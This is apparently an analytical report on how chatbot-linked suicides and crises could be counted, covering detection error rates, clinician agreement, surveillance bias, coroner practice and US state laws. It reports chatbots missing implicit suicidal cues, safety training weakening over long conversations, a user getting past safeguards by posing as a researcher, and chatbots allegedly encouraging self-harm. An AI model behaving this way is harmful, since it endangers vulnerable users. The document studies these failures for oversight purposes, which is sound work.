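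Even with good error rates, an operator would have to count flagged users before applying the correction, because it works on the share of users flagged, while the state laws require the number of notices. An operator that didn't know its specificity exactly could at least publish a range of estimates. In the example, any specificity from 99.8 to 100 per cent would fit the data, and the corresponding estimates run from about 900 to 3,100 users.

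### How well language models detect suicidal thoughts

Researchers have tested many language models on suicidal text, but few of the tests report the two figures this arithmetic requires. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites several good results, including a model that correctly sorted most of a set of tweets into suicidal and off-topic, about as well as human analysts. But the survey finds that most evaluations do not use sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that would matter to a clinician. An overall accuracy score cannot replace these measures, because software that never flagged anyone on the million-user service would still be 99.8 per cent accurate.

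Models have more trouble recognising suicidal thoughts when people express them indirectly. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight widely used models on 1,308 cases built from real-world scenarios and from psychological research on implicit associations with death and on automatic negative thoughts. The models struggled significantly, both to recognise the suicidal thoughts and to respond with suitable support. This is evidence of low sensitivity to implicit statements, but it doesn't show how often the same models would raise a false alarm over ordinary sadness.

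Hanson's example of a model mistaking a remark about death for philosophy comes from a small test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Evaluating LLMs for suicide risk detection*, an online account of that test, contrasts it sharply with a more serious case, in which Gemini gave the 988 number and urged the user to seek help. Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, a pilot study of the same model. They write that earlier work suggests language models can detect suicidal language, but does not show whether the models adjust their responses to the level of risk.

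People may also hide their intentions. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who, while actively suicidal, presented his questions to a chatbot as a student's research. A classifier given only those questions would have had little basis for flagging them. Tests on single messages may also overstate sensitivity for people who talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but give an unsafe answer many messages later, because parts of its safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

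How a chatbot responds can affect what there is to detect. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who disclosed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, to the open-source model OLMo-2-32b. The model often failed to acknowledge the risk factor explicitly, and it became less likely to invite further discussion as clients disclosed more. Real users who received such responses might end the conversation before saying anything a classifier would recognise.

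All these tests used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so current error rates may well be lower. Each new model needs a new test, so an operator can't rely for long on an error rate it has measured.

### Do clinicians agree with one another?

To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know which cases are real. They usually ask clinicians to label the text and treat those labels as the reference standard, meaning they assume the labels are correct. Clinicians do not always agree on the labels.

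OpenAI reported that the experts who helped it assess ChatGPT agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users were suicidal, so this isn't an error rate for the company's estimate of suicidal users. The figure also appears to include agreement by chance. If two clinicians each labelled a random half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on about half of them. Agreement of 74 per cent, the midpoint of OpenAI's range, would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

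Statistics such as kappa and alpha make this adjustment. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report an alpha of 0.77 for six clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They judged five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it detected potential risk. On a quarter of the 450 items, the three clinicians did not all agree. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most serious, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

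That study also includes a rare test of how clinicians judge the user. The researchers had scripted each simulated user's risk as none, low, high or immediate. The clinicians, who saw only the conversation, chose the scripted level 71.6 per cent of the time. Of the 59 ratings that differed, 53 were lower than the scripted level. Perhaps the clinicians underestimated the risk, or perhaps the language models that played the users did not convey it. Either way, software that matched the clinicians perfectly would have scored worse if the researchers had used the script as the reference standard.

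Agreement in the wider field may be lower than in this study. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rating system, and they trained on it together beforehand. They also rated simulated users whose communication style they found only somewhat realistic.

Clinicians agree more readily about what is plainly present in the text. When Judd and colleagues re-analysed another team's ratings of chatbot replies, they found the highest agreement (kappa 0.82) on whether a reply named a specific resource, such as a hotline, and the lowest (0.64) on whether it directly recognised the risk. Similarly, in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, reviewers of patients' files agreed more on suicide attempts (kappa 0.80), which are events, than on suicidal ideation (0.72), which has to be inferred from what someone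 said.

Even rare labelling mistakes matter when cases are rare. If clinicians read the conversations of all million users, correctly identified the 2,000 suicidal ones and mislabelled one in a thousand of the rest, their reference standard would contain 2,998 "cases", 998 of them wrong. Perfect software would flag only the 2,000 real cases, so its measured sensitivity would be 67 per cent.

### What "evidence-based" can mean

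California does not define "evidence-based," and other states are no clearer. Hanson notes that Connecticut's act instead refers to "clinical best practices and expertise," which may only add to the ambiguity. Colorado's draft rules call for tests of sensitivity and specificity, but the results mean little until someone chooses a reference standard.

A model's predictions can be checked against clinicians' labels or the user's own account. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) recruited 79 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviours. For 28 days, the participants answered repeated short surveys about their thoughts while software captured their phone screens every five seconds during use. The researchers could then compare a model's predictions with the participants' own reports.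 Such reports come closer to measuring ideation than a clinician's reading of a transcript does, but some people conceal their thoughts in surveys, and few would accept such close monitoring. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* also notes that suicidal thoughts fluctuate through the day and can escalate to an attempt within minutes, so even an honest answer may not describe the person's state later that day.

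Later deaths would be a more objective standard but a poor one for this purpose, because nearly all correct identifications would count as false alarms. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

The primer also reports that clinicians debate whether to assign risk levels at all. A person can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. People labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, while unnecessary hospital treatment may harm those labelled "high-risk".

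These objections are weaker when an operator needs only to recognise what a user has written, as under SB 243. Bentley and colleagues found that a language model's ratings matched the clinicians' more closely in conversations with imminent risk or open disclosure, although they caution that these subgroups were small. An operator could therefore reasonably call a method evidence-based if it had tested the method on conversations like its own, against labels from several clinicians, and knew the method's error rates and how often the clinicians disagreed. It would have firmer evidence for detecting explicit plans than for detecting passive wishes to be dead, and it should count the two separately.

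### Diagnosis codes and text searches in hospitals

Hospitals have long counted self-harm with imperfect detection methods. The CDC monitors emergency visits for suicidal ideation and self-directed violence in near real time, as Zwald, Holland and colleagues (2020) describe in *Syndromic Surveillance of Suicidal Ideation and Self-Directed Violence*. No one could read every patient's file at that speed, so such systems rely on data such as diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign for records and billing, or the short note on why the patient came in.

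*Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* compared both with a classification of 600 children's emergency visits, of which 144 involved suicidal ideation. The results for ideation were:

| What the search used | Sensitivity | Specificity | Visits flagged | True cases flagged | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes, broad list | 73% | 79% | 203 | 105 | 39 |
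| Reason for the visit | 51% | 87% | 131 | 73 | 71 |
| Either one | 82% | 79% | 215 | 118 | 26 |
| Both together | 42% | 89% | 109 | 60 | 84 |

The four searches counted between 109 and 215 cases in the same 600 visits. The search of reasons for the visit came closest to the true total of 144, with 131, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed about half of the children with suicidal ideation and wrongly counted 58 who did not have it. A chatbot's total could likewise be roughly right even if many of the notices went to the wrong people.

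The codes were also bad at telling thoughts from acts. Of the 203 flagged visits, only 42 involved a suicide attempt. The codes had a positive predictive value of 52 per cent for ideation and 21 per cent for attempts.

Other researchers have found codes to be much more precise. In *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, reviewers checked 200 patients for each outcome and confirmed 96 per cent of codes for ideation and 85 per cent of codes for attempts. All the patients had the relevant code, so the check could not measure how many suicidal patients lacked it. The same team had earlier found only 59 per cent precision for attempts under the previous American coding system. A hospital that counted attempts by code would therefore have had a break in its figures when the system changed, much as an operator would after replacing its classifier.

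Some researchers now use AI to read emergency notes. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, a 2026 Australian study, presents this as a remedy for the inadequacy of diagnosis codes alone. Hospitals have one advantage over chatbot operators in identifying self-harm, because a clinician has usually met the patient and can ask what happened.

### Hospitals that looked harder

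Hospital blood clot rates show why comparing companies by their reported numbers can mislead. After surgery, a clot can form in a deep vein, often in the leg, and may travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Preventive treatment can reduce the risk, so American health authorities began to publish clot rates as a measure of hospital quality. But many clots cause no symptoms, and doctors find them only if they order a scan.

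In June 2011, Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University warned of surveillance bias in hospital outcome measures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Clark (2011), in the trade outlet HealthLeaders' report *Pronovost*, summarises their concern that some hospitals look worse than competitors because they search harder for complications and therefore find more. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* reports that they thought the science of measuring outcomes lagged behind the desire to publish them. They did not object to publication itself.

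Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested whether hospitals that scan more patients for clots also record more clots. They used 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals, which they divided into four groups by scanning rate. The group that scanned least performed 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for the patients' risk. The group that scanned most performed 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often, yet they recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000, compared with 4.8 at the hospitals with the fewest such signs. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might therefore have chosen one that rarely scanned for clots.

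Like a hospital that scans often, a chatbot operator with sensitive detection software may look worse than a rival because it counts more incidents.

The parallel is imperfect because nobody confirms a chatbot's flags, and a more sensitive setting adds false cases along with true ones. A scan usually confirms that a clot exists, so most of the extra clots were probably real. Doctors also order scans because patients have symptoms, so some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients had more clots. In their systematic review, *Does Surveillance Bias Influence the Validity of Measures of Inpatient Complications?*, Chan, Rosen and colleagues (2017) regard the evidence on surgical patients as circumstantial for this kind of reason. The case for surveillance bias is stronger for chatbots in this respect, because a classifier can scan every conversation whether or not anything seems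 wrong, and its threshold does not depend on how ill the users are.

Finding more cases does not necessarily prevent more harm. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found clots in 5.5 per cent of patients when doctors scanned only for clinical reasons, 15.1 per cent when they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and 20.7 per cent when they scanned twice a week. Each of the last two figures comes from a single group of patients, so other differences may have contributed. According to the paper, routine scanning finds more clots in the veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs. Software that responds to milder statements may likewise find many more users without preventing more suicides, and a referral count cannot show whether more were prevented.

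Bilimoria and colleagues could detect the bias because insurance claims recorded the scans as well as the clots. The state chatbot laws do not require a comparable measure of how thoroughly an operator's software searches. The referral-accuracy figure in Colorado's draft rules would help expose false alarms, but it would not count the users the software missed. In the earlier example, an operator that raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would improve its accuracy from 64 to 93 per cent but would miss 600 suicidal users instead of 200.

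## Linking deaths and injuries to chatbot use

An operator could have an accurate count of referrals and still not know whether any of its users had died. To link a death to a chatbot, an investigator must establish that the person died by suicide, that they had used the chatbot, and that the use contributed to the death. Evidence for one of these points does not establish the others. A coroner may be certain of a suicide without looking at the person's phone, and a long chat history about suicide does not show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

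### Suicides that official records miss

In the United States, a coroner or medical examiner rules an unnatural death a suicide, an accident, a homicide or undetermined. A ruling of suicide requires evidence that the person meant to die. Drug poisonings often leave no such evidence, as Rockett, Caine and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fatal self-injury in the United States, 1999–2018*. Without a note, a known earlier attempt or a record of severe mental illness, officials tend to call such a death an accident. From 2009 to 2018 they classed 84 per cent of fatal drug poisonings as accidents, 10 per cent as suicides and 6 per cent as undetermined.

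Nobody knows how many of the drug deaths classified as accidents were suicides. According to *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States*, the accident category mixes misclassified suicides with deaths of people who took drugs deliberately but did not intend to die that day. Coroners may also have reasons to avoid a finding of suicide. *Exploring coronial determination of intent for poisoning-related deaths in Australia, 2001–2013* lists stigma, religious concerns and the family's loss of a life insurance payment if the policy is recent.

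Rockett and colleagues avoid the question of intent by using a broader measure, self-injury mortality, which counts recorded suicides plus 80 per cent of accidental drug deaths and 90 per cent of undetermined ones among people aged 15 and over. On this measure the US rate was 35.1 per 100,000 in 2017, while the suicide rate in 2018 was 14.8. The states also rank differently. In 2017 and 2018 Montana had the highest suicide rate and the District of Columbia the lowest, but they ranked twenty-first and eleventh for self-injury mortality.

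The 80 and 90 per cent figures are assumptions, and the paper accepts that most of the added deaths would not meet the usual test of intent to die, so the broader measure is not a corrected count of suicides. But the changed rankings show how much a comparison between states can depend on how officials classify drug deaths. Anyone who compared suicides among chatbot users in two states would face the same problem.

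Chat logs could help coroners classify deaths more accurately but bias comparisons between chatbot users and non-users. *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths* (Rockett, Caine and colleagues, 2018) stresses that investigators rarely have a suicide note or psychiatric history, and that this evidence strongly influences their decisions. A conversation in which someone described a plan to die could serve the same purpose as a note. Suppose that 1,000 chatbot users and 1,000 similar non-users die by suicide, and that coroners recognise 70 per cent of suicides when they have a chat log and 50 per cent when they don't. If they read every user's log, official records will show 700 suicides among users and 500 among non-users, although the true numbers are equal.

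### The English standard of proof

Until 26 July 2018, a coroner in England and Wales could record a suicide only if the evidence proved it beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. A High Court case then lowered the legal standard, so a coroner needed only to find suicide more likely than not.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) examined the effect. Its definition of suicide has long included deaths of undetermined intent as well as those that coroners attribute to intentional self-harm, because it assumes that most of the undetermined deaths are probably suicides. The rates below are per 100,000 people, by year of registration, and the last row is the sum of the other two.

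| Category | 2017 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional self-harm | 7.7 | 10.1 | +31% |
| Undetermined intent | 1.8 | 1.3 | −28% |
| Both together | 9.5 | 11.4 | +20% |

Deaths classified as intentional self-harm rose by nearly a third, partly because coroners now put deaths in this category that they would once have left undetermined. The ONS definition counts both categories, so this shift does not affect its total.

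The combined rate rose too, and the ONS thinks the new standard likely contributed. It found some evidence of a step up in 2018 beyond the existing trend, but its statistical model did not estimate the size of the step. Scotland's rate also rose in 2018 and 2019, although the standard there did not change. Accidental deaths did not fall, as they should have if coroners were now recording some of them as suicides, though a growing number of drug deaths may have hidden a decrease.

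*The Potential Impact of Changes in Burden of Proof to Determine Suicide* (Swinand, 2024) compared the change in recorded suicides in England and Wales with the change in Ireland, which had kept its standard of proof, and attributed an increase of about 8 to 20 per cent to the new standard in England and Wales. The estimate assumes that the two places otherwise followed similar trends, which Scotland's experience gives some reason to doubt. Still, even the lower figure is large compared with any effect that a chatbot is likely to have on a national total.

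A suicide in England or Wales enters the statistics only after an inquest. For deaths registered in 2024, the median delay was 199 days in England and 269 in Wales. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, found that newspapers had reported the rate of suicides registered in 2023 as the rate of suicides that occurred that year. An operator that matched its 2026 users against deaths registered in 2026 would miss many who died that year.

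### How a death comes to light

When a user dies, the operator usually sees only an inactive account and has to learn of the death from someone else. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst whose parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly but not how much she had confided to the chatbot. In a case like hers, nobody can link the death to chatbot use without reading the chat history. Cole's *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly coming to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. His case became public through a lawsuit and a former partner who wanted people to know about it.

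Deaths are much less likely to become known when there is no persistent relative, no lawyer and no accessible phone. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) shows how selective the public record is. Chung and colleagues searched English and French news for specific people whose mental health had reportedly worsened after chatbot use. They found 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles and a police or medical report in one.

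The review's percentages are easy to misuse because they describe articles, not people. Its abstract gives suicide deaths as 35 of 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. A death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 concerned a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The difference probably reflects what journalists choose to cover, since a teenager who survives a crisis seldom makes the news. Chung and colleagues say they have no total number of users and so cannot estimate risk.

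### What Adam's Law would capture

Adam's Law, California's act on children's chatbot safety, comes closest of the state laws to imposing a duty concerning actual deaths and injuries. According to the text on GovBuddy, an operator has to act if it "knows" that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". It must then notify a parent, if practicable and if it has not already done so, and keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. It may not delete the account during that time.

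The words "based on" can be read in two ways. They may describe how the operator knows about the harm, in which case the duty covers what it learned from the conversations. A child might tell the chatbot about an injury, but the conversations would rarely reveal a death, so the law would hardly ever apply to deaths. The words may instead describe why the child died. The duty would then begin only when the operator knew that its chatbot had led to the death, which few companies would admit while a lawsuit was possible. A court might well prefer a broader reading, because the legislature clearly meant to cover some deaths.

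"Knows" is a narrow trigger on either reading. The act does not require an operator to search for outcomes, follow up with a child who has stopped writing, or check death records. An operator that suspects a death but does not confirm it may have no duty to report it.

The same record-keeping duty applies when an operator "has provided notice" under the act's crisis protocol. But even when the threat is imminent, that protocol lets the operator give the child direct access to a crisis line instead of notifying a linked parent. Under a literal reading, an operator that offers only the crisis line has not given notice and need not keep the conversation. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. The final text requires notice only "as soon as practicable"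 and, in such cases, only if it would not put the child in serious danger.

Two new channels could bring in reports from outside the operators. Operators that allow child users must let third parties report child safety incidents directly to them, and by 1 January 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. The table applies the act to hypothetical cases.

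| Event | Parent notice and records | Report or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old tells the chatbot that she has seriously injured herself | Probably required | Possible, if someone else finds out |
| A 15-year-old dies and his parents tell the operator | Records probably required, but the wording leaves room for dispute | Yes, to the operator |
| A 15-year-old dies and nobody looks at her chats | None | None |
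| A 16-year-old evades the age check of an adults-only service and dies | None | Possible, to the attorney general |
| A 40-year-old dies and his former partner complains | None | Possible, to the attorney general, if she counts as a consumer |

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the act requires an operator that identifies and excludes minors to meet only the age-check requirements. Gordon and Rottenberg were adults, so the incident duties would not have covered either of them.

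The third-party channel may matter most, since an operator that has received a parent's detailed report will struggle to claim ignorance. Preserving conversations that an operator could otherwise delete would also help investigators and families. But neither the operator nor the attorney general has to count the reports or publish a total. If they did so voluntarily, the totals would probably rise steeply in the first years just because more people had heard of the channels.

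### What researchers have found so far

As of October 2025, there was no known systematic monitoring, according to a collection of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025). The largest search of medical records since then comes from Denmark, where researchers looked through the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms. Two assessors judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. For 11 of these patients the main problem was delusions, and for six it was suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients appeared to have used chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

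The figure of six in nearly 54,000 is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. A patient was counted only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. Mentions rose over the period, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the increase. This is surveillance bias, which also affected hospital blood clot rates. Østergaard also believes that the study found only a small fraction of the cases, which is plausible, but the data can't show how many it missed.

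The researchers stated that their notes were not evidence that chatbots had caused anything, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard nevertheless advises people with severe mental illness to be cautious, which is reasonable even without proof. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database, cites the study but states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health "and even suicides". A count of that database's entries would therefore include a causal claim that the researchers had disclaimed.

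Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0 per cent that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are far higher than the 36 press cases would suggest, but they depend on what the respondents understood by "encouraged", and nobody checked their answers against chat logs. The questions were also about what the chatbot did, so the answers don't show how many of these adolescents went on to hurt themselves.

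None of this work establishes how often chatbot use leads to self-harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 publications, reports that dependent use correlates with mental health symptoms. That correlation could arise because chatbots make people ill, because ill people turn to chatbots, or for both reasons.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

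Large services will have users who die by suicide even if their chatbots have no effect. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives an age-adjusted US rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people for 2024. At that rate, there would be 6,850 suicides a year among 50 million American users. The unadjusted rate, based on 48,824 suicides that year in a population of about 340 million, is 14.4 per 100,000, which would mean about 7,200 deaths.

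A short interval between chatbot use and a death or injury is weak evidence of a link if the person used the chatbot often. Twenty of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed placed the event within 48 hours of chatbot use. But if all 50 million people used the chatbot every day, each of the 6,850 deaths would occur within about a day of a conversation. A short interval is stronger evidence if the person rarely used the chatbot, and much stronger if the last conversation was about suicide.

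Vaccine safety officials handle this problem by comparing observed cases with expected ones. They choose a condition and a period after vaccination, then use the condition's rate before the vaccine was introduced to calculate how many cases to expect without it. Suppose that 10 million people receive a vaccine and that a nerve disorder normally affects 2 in 100,000 people a year. About 23 of them would develop it within six weeks anyway (10,000,000 × 2 ÷ 100,000 × 6 ÷ 52). Officials would have reason to investigate if doctors reported 60 cases, but they couldn't conclude from 20 reports that the vaccine is safe, because doctors don't report every case.

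The method works best for rare conditions, and suicide is too common for it to detect a small effect. With 6,850 expected deaths, ordinary chance variation is about 165 in either direction (twice the square root of the total). A chatbot that caused 100 deaths a year could easily go unnoticed. The 36 press cases are far below the expected number, but this is not evidence of safety, since journalists hear of only a small fraction of suicides.

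The background count of suicides also changes as more death certificates arrive. In *Mortality in the United States*, published in July, Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026) put suicides in 2025 at 48,789, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, later certificates had turned that fall into a rise of nearly 250, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). Neither the July fall nor the September rise would have been sound evidence about whether chatbots were raising the suicide rate.

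The more serious difficulty is that chatbot users may differ from non-users. A study of Ontario pupils, which Medical Dialogues summarises, found that those who sought emotional support from AI were more likely to be in distress. The adolescent review cites a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that a fifth of young Americans ask chatbots for mental health advice, so this group is not small.

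A modest difference in who uses a chatbot could produce a large excess of suicides among its users, even if the chatbot caused none of them. Suppose that 5 per cent of the general population belong to a high-risk group whose suicide rate is five times everyone else's, and that this group makes up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users. The users' overall rate would then be about 17 per cent above the national one (1.4 ÷ 1.2), and there would be nearly 8,000 suicides among 50 million users instead of 6,850. An observer might wrongly blame the chatbot for the more than 1,100 extra deaths. Conversely, if a service attracts mostly people at low risk, its users may have a below-average suicide rate even while the chatbot harms some of them.

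Researchers therefore need to compare users with non-users of the same age and sex whose mental health was similar before the users began using the chatbot. When operators introduce a safeguard, they could provide a stronger comparison by giving it first to a random half of users and later linking both halves to death records. Linking would raise the privacy problems of any list of suicidal people. The comparison would also require an enormous number of users. Even with 25 million in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of about 165 deaths, or 5 per cent of the roughly 3,400 expected in each.

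Non-fatal suicide attempts far outnumber deaths. According to *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, an estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over reported a suicide attempt in 2024, about 59 for every death. A study of attempts could detect a smaller effect with fewer people than a study of deaths, but it would depend on surveys or hospital visits to find the attempts.

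### Judging a single case

Even if the total number of deaths is no higher than expected, a chatbot may have contributed to one of them. Drug and vaccine regulators assess individual cases with structured questions, so that two reviewers with the same file are more likely to agree. In the World Health Organization's method for vaccines, reviewers first confirm the diagnosis. They then ask whether something else could explain the event, whether other research shows that the vaccine can cause it, and whether the timing fits. They can class the event as consistent with a causal link, inconsistent with one, indeterminate, or, if the file has too little information, unclassifiable.

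Doctors can sometimes get stronger evidence that a drug caused a symptom by stopping the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, and occasionally by restarting the drug to see whether the symptom returns. Neither is possible after a death. A survivor might stop using a chatbot and feel better, but by then she may also have started treatment or told her family, which could explain the improvement.

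Unlike a drug, a chatbot may leave a full record of its exchange with the user. Reviewers can read whether the chatbot encouraged the user, gave harmful information, or urged them to call someone, and whether the user's plans became more definite before or after its replies. But the log doesn't cover the rest of the user's life. Only 4 of the 71 articles in Chung and colleagues' review explicitly acknowledged another possible explanation, such as an existing illness.

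*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one psychiatric patient. The clinicians counted the chatbot among several factors that interacted and made the patient worse, but they did not consider it the primary cause. After a suicide, too, the evidence will often show at most that a chatbot was one of several factors. That finding is still useful, because an operator can change its chatbot's replies even if it can do nothing about a user's illness or debts.

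### Estimating missed cases from two lists

If two independent sources each record some of the deaths, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that a researcher wants to know how many people in a state died by suicide in a given year after discussing suicide with a chatbot. A list from lawsuits contains 30 such deaths, a list from coroners' files contains 40, and 12 people appear on both. The coroners' list includes 12 of the 30 people in the lawsuits, or 40 per cent. If it also includes 40 per cent of all the deaths, the total must be 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. As a formula:

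**estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both**

The estimated total here is 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100 deaths. The two lists together contain 58 different people (30 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 42 deaths are on neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 97, with a 95 per cent range from about 65 to 129.

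The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a death on one list is as likely as any other death to be on the other. Suppose coroners tend to examine a phone only after a family's lawyer asks them to. The overlap might then be 24 instead of 12, and the formula would give a total of 50, with only four deaths missed. The researcher would conclude that the lists were nearly complete, when the overlap was high only because cases on one list had led to entries on the other. If being on one list made a death less likely to be on the other, the estimate would be too high. An overlap of six, for example, would give a total of 200.

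News reports and lawsuits would therefore make a poor pair of lists, since nearly all the articles with information on legal action in Chung and colleagues' review mentioned a lawsuit. Coroners' files and a survey of bereaved families would be a better pair. The researcher would also have to apply one case definition to both lists, match names correctly, and use lists that cover the same place and period. A third list would help because it would let statisticians test for some kinds of dependence between the other two.

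The estimate misses deaths that had no chance of appearing on any list, however many lists are used. For example, if nobody ever unlocked the person's phone, neither the coroner nor the family could report the conversations. Even a good estimate covers all deaths after chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot helped to cause them.

### Recording chatbot use in death registries

The most promising American source for such a list is the National Violent Death Reporting System, which the CDC runs with the states. It covers suicides, homicides and some other deaths, including those of undetermined intent, and has had funding for every state since 2018. For each death, trained staff combine the death certificate with the coroner's or medical examiner's report and the police report. They code circumstances such as a known mental illness, a recent argument or a suicide note, and write short narratives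 of what happened.

This system would be a good place to add a field for chatbot use. The field would cover adults as well as children, and every company's products, without relying on companies to report on themselves. As of early December 2026, the CDC does not appear to have announced one. Individual coroners may mention a chatbot in their findings, but none appears to publish a regular count. Until then, researchers could search the registry's narratives for chatbot names, much as the Danish team searched psychiatric notes.

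A coroner can also consider whether a product contributed to a death. At the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, the coroner Andrew Walker found that harmful online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He had seen much of what social media platforms had shown her. Few American death investigations have the time or legal powers to obtain that much material.

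The registry would have the same weakness, because its staff can code only what investigators wrote down. The field for chatbot use would need at least three answers: use found, no use found after a search, and not examined. A tick-box would not distinguish the last two. If police routinely searched phones in one county but not in the next, the first county would appear to have far more chatbot-related suicides. The national figure would also rise as investigators became more aware of chatbot use and checked for it more often, even if such suicides had not become more common.

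Records would also need to include what the conversations were about. Once chatbots are as common as search engines, most people who die by suicide will have used one, as will most people who die in car crashes. A finding that 60 per cent of suicides involved a chatbot user would mean little if 60 per cent of similar people in the population used one too. The dates and topics of conversations would be more informative, especially whether the person had discussed suicide and how the chatbot replied.

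For people who survive, the equivalent record would have to come from clinicians. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* offers questions they could ask, including whether a patient has talked to an AI about suicide or turned to one during a crisis, and what happened. It is not a tool for assessing suicide risk. But if emergency departments asked the same questions of every patient who came in after self-harm and of similar patients who came in for other reasons, researchers could compare chatbot use in the two groups.

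## How incentives change what is reported

Unlike coroners and registry staff, operators have money at stake in how many suicides involve a chatbot. They also choose the detection threshold, the display rule and the definition of a referral used in their own published counts. An operator that fears a lawsuit over a missed crisis has a reason to show notices freely, but fear of headlines, regulators and court demands for internal documents also gives it reasons to define a crisis narrowly, set a high threshold, or avoid looking for crises.

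### What a missed crisis can cost

California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon's act sets the same amounts. Oregon's attorney general has no power to enforce the act, according to the law firm Miller Nash, so it can be enforced only through private suits.

Washington's legislature instead made a violation an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Hunton explains that both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can sue, but Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that plaintiffs get no fixed sum per violation. A court may triple their actual damages, up to a $25,000 cap, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Gluck suggests that the fixed sums in California and Oregon may give operators there a stronger incentive.

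| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits | Yes, for injury in fact | Yes, for loss of money or property or other injury in fact | Yes, under the Consumer Protection Act |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, which a court may triple up to a cap |
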